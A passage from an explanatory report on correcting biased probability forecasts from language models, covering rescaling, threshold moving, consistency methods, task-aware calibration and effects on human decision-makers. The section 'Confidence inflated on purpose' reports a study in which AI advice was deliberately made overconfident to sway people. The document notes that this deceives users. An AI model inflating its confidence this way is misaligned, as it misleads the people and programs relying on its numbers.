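Neither parameter can improve discrimination, because a positive slope keeps the forecasts in the same order. If a model rates a strong project and a weak one at 60%, any formula will give them the same corrected figure. *Change My View?* (2026) gives an example in which older Llama 3.1 models predicted whether someone on an online debate forum would be persuaded. Rescaling cut the larger model's Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238, but this was still about 3% worse than the study's reference forecast.

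Better discrimination takes more information or more training. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* describes a Qwen model trained on biological hypotheses with known answers. The best version of the model reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75 for Claude Opus 5. When the researchers trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, the calibration carried over but the discrimination didn't. The training had given the model a sensible probability scale, but not the knowledge needed to rank hypotheses in the new area.

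### One correction or several

A model's estimates can be too high on one kind of question and too low on another, and a single correction formula averages the two errors. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* handles this with a common slope and shift plus a separate offset for each of nine question sources.

Correcting each category separately takes more outcomes than making one correction for all of them. If 65 of 100 events rated at 80% happen, the 95% confidence interval for the shift in log-odds runs from about −1.18 to −0.36, so a stated 50% could be corrected to anything from 24% to 41%. With ten outcomes per category, the corrections would be mostly noise. For forecasts that did not come from a language model, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits one formula to all the outcomes and another to each category, then gives the category's own formula a weight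 of *n*/(*n* + 50), where *n* is the number of outcomes in that category. A category with 10 outcomes gets a weight of 17%, and one with 450 gets 90%.

Even with enough data, the formula may not transfer to new questions. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) found that the best parameters differed substantially between two sets of forecasting questions. On one set, PolyGym, the slope was 0.56 and the shift −0.51. Those values lower 80% to 57% but only raise 20% to 22%, so the correction falls mostly on confident "yes" forecasts. On the other set, a formula designed for that pattern had a better Brier score (0.2006) than Platt scaling, which scored 0.2069 when fitted on PolyGym and 0.2033 even when fitted on the test questions themselves.

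Testing a correction on data too similar to the data it was fitted to can make it look better than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its own historical results may be optimistic because forecasts of the same question for other dates could remain in the fitting data. If a correction is fitted only to funded projects, the optimizer's curse can also lead it to adjust a model that had no bias.

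### Moving the threshold instead

For a single yes-or-no decision, a company can move the threshold instead of correcting the estimates. With the shift of −0.77, a corrected 60% corresponds to a stated 76%, so funding every project with a stated 76% or more gives the same decisions as correcting each estimate and keeping the 60% threshold. The two methods are equivalent whenever the correction preserves the ranking of the forecasts.

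Moving the threshold also requires less knowledge, because the company only has to find the stated probability at which 60% of projects succeed, not a formula for the whole scale. This is easier if the model is optimistic, because the threshold has to rise into a range where the company already funds projects and sees their outcomes. If the model is pessimistic, the threshold has to fall into a range where the company has always rejected projects and so hasn't seen how they would turn out.

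The equivalence ends when anyone uses the number for something else. If the company has 100 projects rated at 80%, it will still budget for 80 successes when it should expect 65. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps will also give a result that is too high, and every user with a different threshold will need a separate adjustment.

Two teams can also unknowingly correct the same bias twice. If one raises the funding threshold to 76% and the other later recalibrates the model, a project will need an uncorrected estimate of 87% to get funded.

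### Asking more than once

Recalibration needs outcomes, which may take years to arrive. Some methods try to do without them by asking the model more questions.

One is the averaging that cancelled the yes-bias in OptimismBench, which combines the success estimate with 100 minus the failure estimate. The start-up that Cho and Koshiyama use as an example, with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, gets (70 + 85)/2 = 77.5%. (Dividing 70 by the total of 85 would give 82%, so even the choice of arithmetic matters.)

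Averaging does not correct a bias when the two answers already add up to 100%. Answers of 70% that an event will happen and 30% that it won't still give an estimate of 70%. Averaging can also increase the error. If the start-up's true chance were 60%, the direct answer of 70% would be 10 points too high, and the average of 77.5% would be 17.5 points too high.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* measured how much making forecasts consistent improves their accuracy on questions with known outcomes. When GPT-5.1 forecast an event and its opposite separately, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). The questions also covered sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and events that imply one another. Changing the forecasts as little as possible to remove every contradiction improved the Brier score by only 2.8%.

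An example from the paper shows why the gain is small. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second chance can't be higher than the first. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong.

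A small model trained to reconcile related forecasts improved the Brier score by 9.3% when given the reasoning behind each forecast, but by 2.7% when given only the numbers. Averaging ten answers to the same question improved it by 6.6%, and the difference between that and 9.3% could be due to chance. Brier scores don't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, so none of these gains is evidence that the bias shrank.

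#### Several estimates in one answer

A variant that takes less compute asks for several estimates in a single answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five probabilities, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. In one example, the model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%, while its direct answer was 2%.

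The main study included 45 preregistered tests on problems such as anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and hindsight. Some compared the two ways of asking, and others checked for the bias itself. Only 11 showed a reliable effect in either direction, and only one of those effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about. In that test, asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates made its answers worse. When told that something had happened, it gave the event a probability about 11 points further from 100%. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 5.5's probability was 4 points closer to 100%.

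A follow-up with four other models used problems that have an exact answer:

| What the model had to give | Error when updating on evidence | Error when combining two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Using several estimates instead of one gave worse results on the first kind of problem and better results on the second, although one model, Gemma 4, accounts for much of the improvement. Asking for weights made the results worse on both kinds. The request seems to have changed the estimates themselves, because using or ignoring the weights in the same set of answers changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

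Jhang also compared ways of dividing 100% among three options. The average error was 8.7 points when the model had to make its figures add up to 100, 7.4 when software rescaled them afterwards, and 7.0 when the software asked about each option separately and then rescaled the answers. The last two are too close to tell apart, and neither method reliably made the model rank the right option first more often.

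These methods, like warning a model about its own optimism, change the answers without checking whether the change is in the right direction. The arithmetic result is impressive, but it depends on the problem containing all the numbers needed to solve it, and a business plan doesn't contain all the numbers needed for a forecast.

### Calibrating for one task

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, start from the decision. Their method has four steps:

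1. Ask the model the same question 20 times and sort the answers into a few categories, such as ratings from 0 to 4.
2. Treat the share of answers in each category as the model's probability for it.
3. Correct these probabilities with a formula fitted to cases where the right answer is known.
4. Choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, given what each kind of mistake costs in this task.

If the correction is ideal, deciding from the corrected probabilities does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses only the model's probabilities. The proof doesn't cover rules that use other information, or results in individual cases.

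Tomov and colleagues tested the method on four open models. When Qwen3-30B rated how similar two sentences were, its average error fell from 1.18 to 0.67. A one-parameter correction, which can only make all the probabilities more or less extreme, left the error at 1.18. When the same model had to decide whether to use a tool, ask for more information or decline, its accuracy rose from 75% to 79%.

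The corrections show what was wrong with the models. In a task where answering is worthwhile above a 25% chance of being right, the corrections in effect raised the threshold on the models' original probabilities to about 70%. In another task, the corrected model never gave the top rating of 4, because a 3 was the better choice on average whenever the uncorrected model would have given a 4.

Expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly unrelated to how much a task gained from correction. A measure based on the task's own losses predicted the gains well. This measure applies Hu and Wu's fixed decision loss to language models. So a company can't use a published ECE to judge whether correction is worthwhile. It needs labelled cases from its own task, and a separate correction for each task.

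*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a correction for pipelines that pass on confidence in words instead of numbers. Software estimates how confident an answer would sound to readers, corrects that estimate with Platt scaling, and looks up hedging phrases that match the corrected figure. A language model then rewrites the answer using those phrases. An overconfident "almost certainly" might become "probably", though a later summary could still drop the hedge.

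### When people already discount the model

A correction that works in software can misfire when a person reads the result. Suppose a manager has learned that a model is 10 points too high and subtracts 10 points before giving its estimate a weight of 0.4. The manager's own estimate is 60%, and the model gives 75% when 65% would be right:

| | Model's estimate | As the manager reads it | Final estimate |
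|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 75% | 65% | 62% |
| After recalibration, manager not told | 65% | 55% | 58% |

By correcting the model's estimate, the company has caused the manager to make the wrong decision. A manager who gives the model less weight would do less damage, but would still rely too little on estimates that are now good.

Telling the manager about the change may not solve the problem. People in Li and Steyvers' dot experiment needed dozens of trials to learn an adjustment. Because they worked with the same AI throughout, the experiment doesn't show how quickly people drop an adjustment that has become wrong.

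#### Confidence inflated on purpose

Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning suggests choosing whatever number leads people to the best decision, even if the number is wrong. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on the paintings, cities, sarcasm and income tasks described earlier. The original advice was fairly well calibrated, but people often ignored it.

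The researchers first trained a model to predict whether people would use the advice and, if so, how far they would follow it. They then searched for the adjustment to the advice, a slope and a shift, that would make people's final answers most accurate. The adjustment never changed which answer the advice favoured, but it made the advice much more confident.

In a new experiment with 50 people per task, the inflated advice led to more accurate final answers than the original advice in nearly all tasks. Among British participants, the gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Inflation helped because the advice was more accurate than the people. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people on their own were right 64% of the time. In simulations, the benefit fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

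The objection is that this deceives the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI can mislead people in their experiments, and they state that the method isn't suitable for practical use. They also assumed that users don't change how they respond to the advice, but people who get feedback would probably notice the inflation and start to discount it, which would bring back the original problem. An inflated number is also wrong for everyone else who receives it, including any program that compares it with a threshold. A person who already gives the advice full weight will end up overconfident.

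#### Withholding predictions

Another approach is to hide the predictions that are likely to do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treated patients with acute respiratory failure, as in the earlier trial of heatmaps. Each clinician first handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of the same three causes. For about half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to them. To make the test more realistic, the researchers also had the AI withhold some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

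These are the results for the diagnoses where the AI would have done harm:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding brought needless treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. The remaining 7-point gap in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, or paid more attention to the diseases for which they saw predictions. Yet every clinician in the group had to confirm beforehand that a prediction could be withheld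 whether or not the patient had the disease. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory.

Hiding a biased number can thus bias the person's own judgment. The experiment also gave withholding an unrealistic advantage by using the patients' confirmed diagnoses, which no real system would have, to decide what to hide. A company would have to rely on something like the model's own uncertainty, and a strongly biased model may show the least uncertainty where its errors are largest.

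### Correction as a routine step

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system that routinely corrects its forecasts, developed by Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm. The system averages several forecasts of the same question, then applies Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3 to counter the models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. This gave the best Brier score of the methods the developers compared. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, while those near 50% hardly changed.

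This is evidence that a routine correction can improve forecasts, but it corrects only hedging, where estimates are too close to 50%. The formula has no shift, so an estimate of 50% stays at 50% however optimistic the model is. The fixed slope also didn't transfer reliably, and it slightly worsened the GPT-5.1 forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a paper partly from the same lab. To correct consistent optimism or pessimism, a company would need to add a shift, fit both the shift and the slope to outcomes from its own questions, and check them again whenever the model or the prompt changes.
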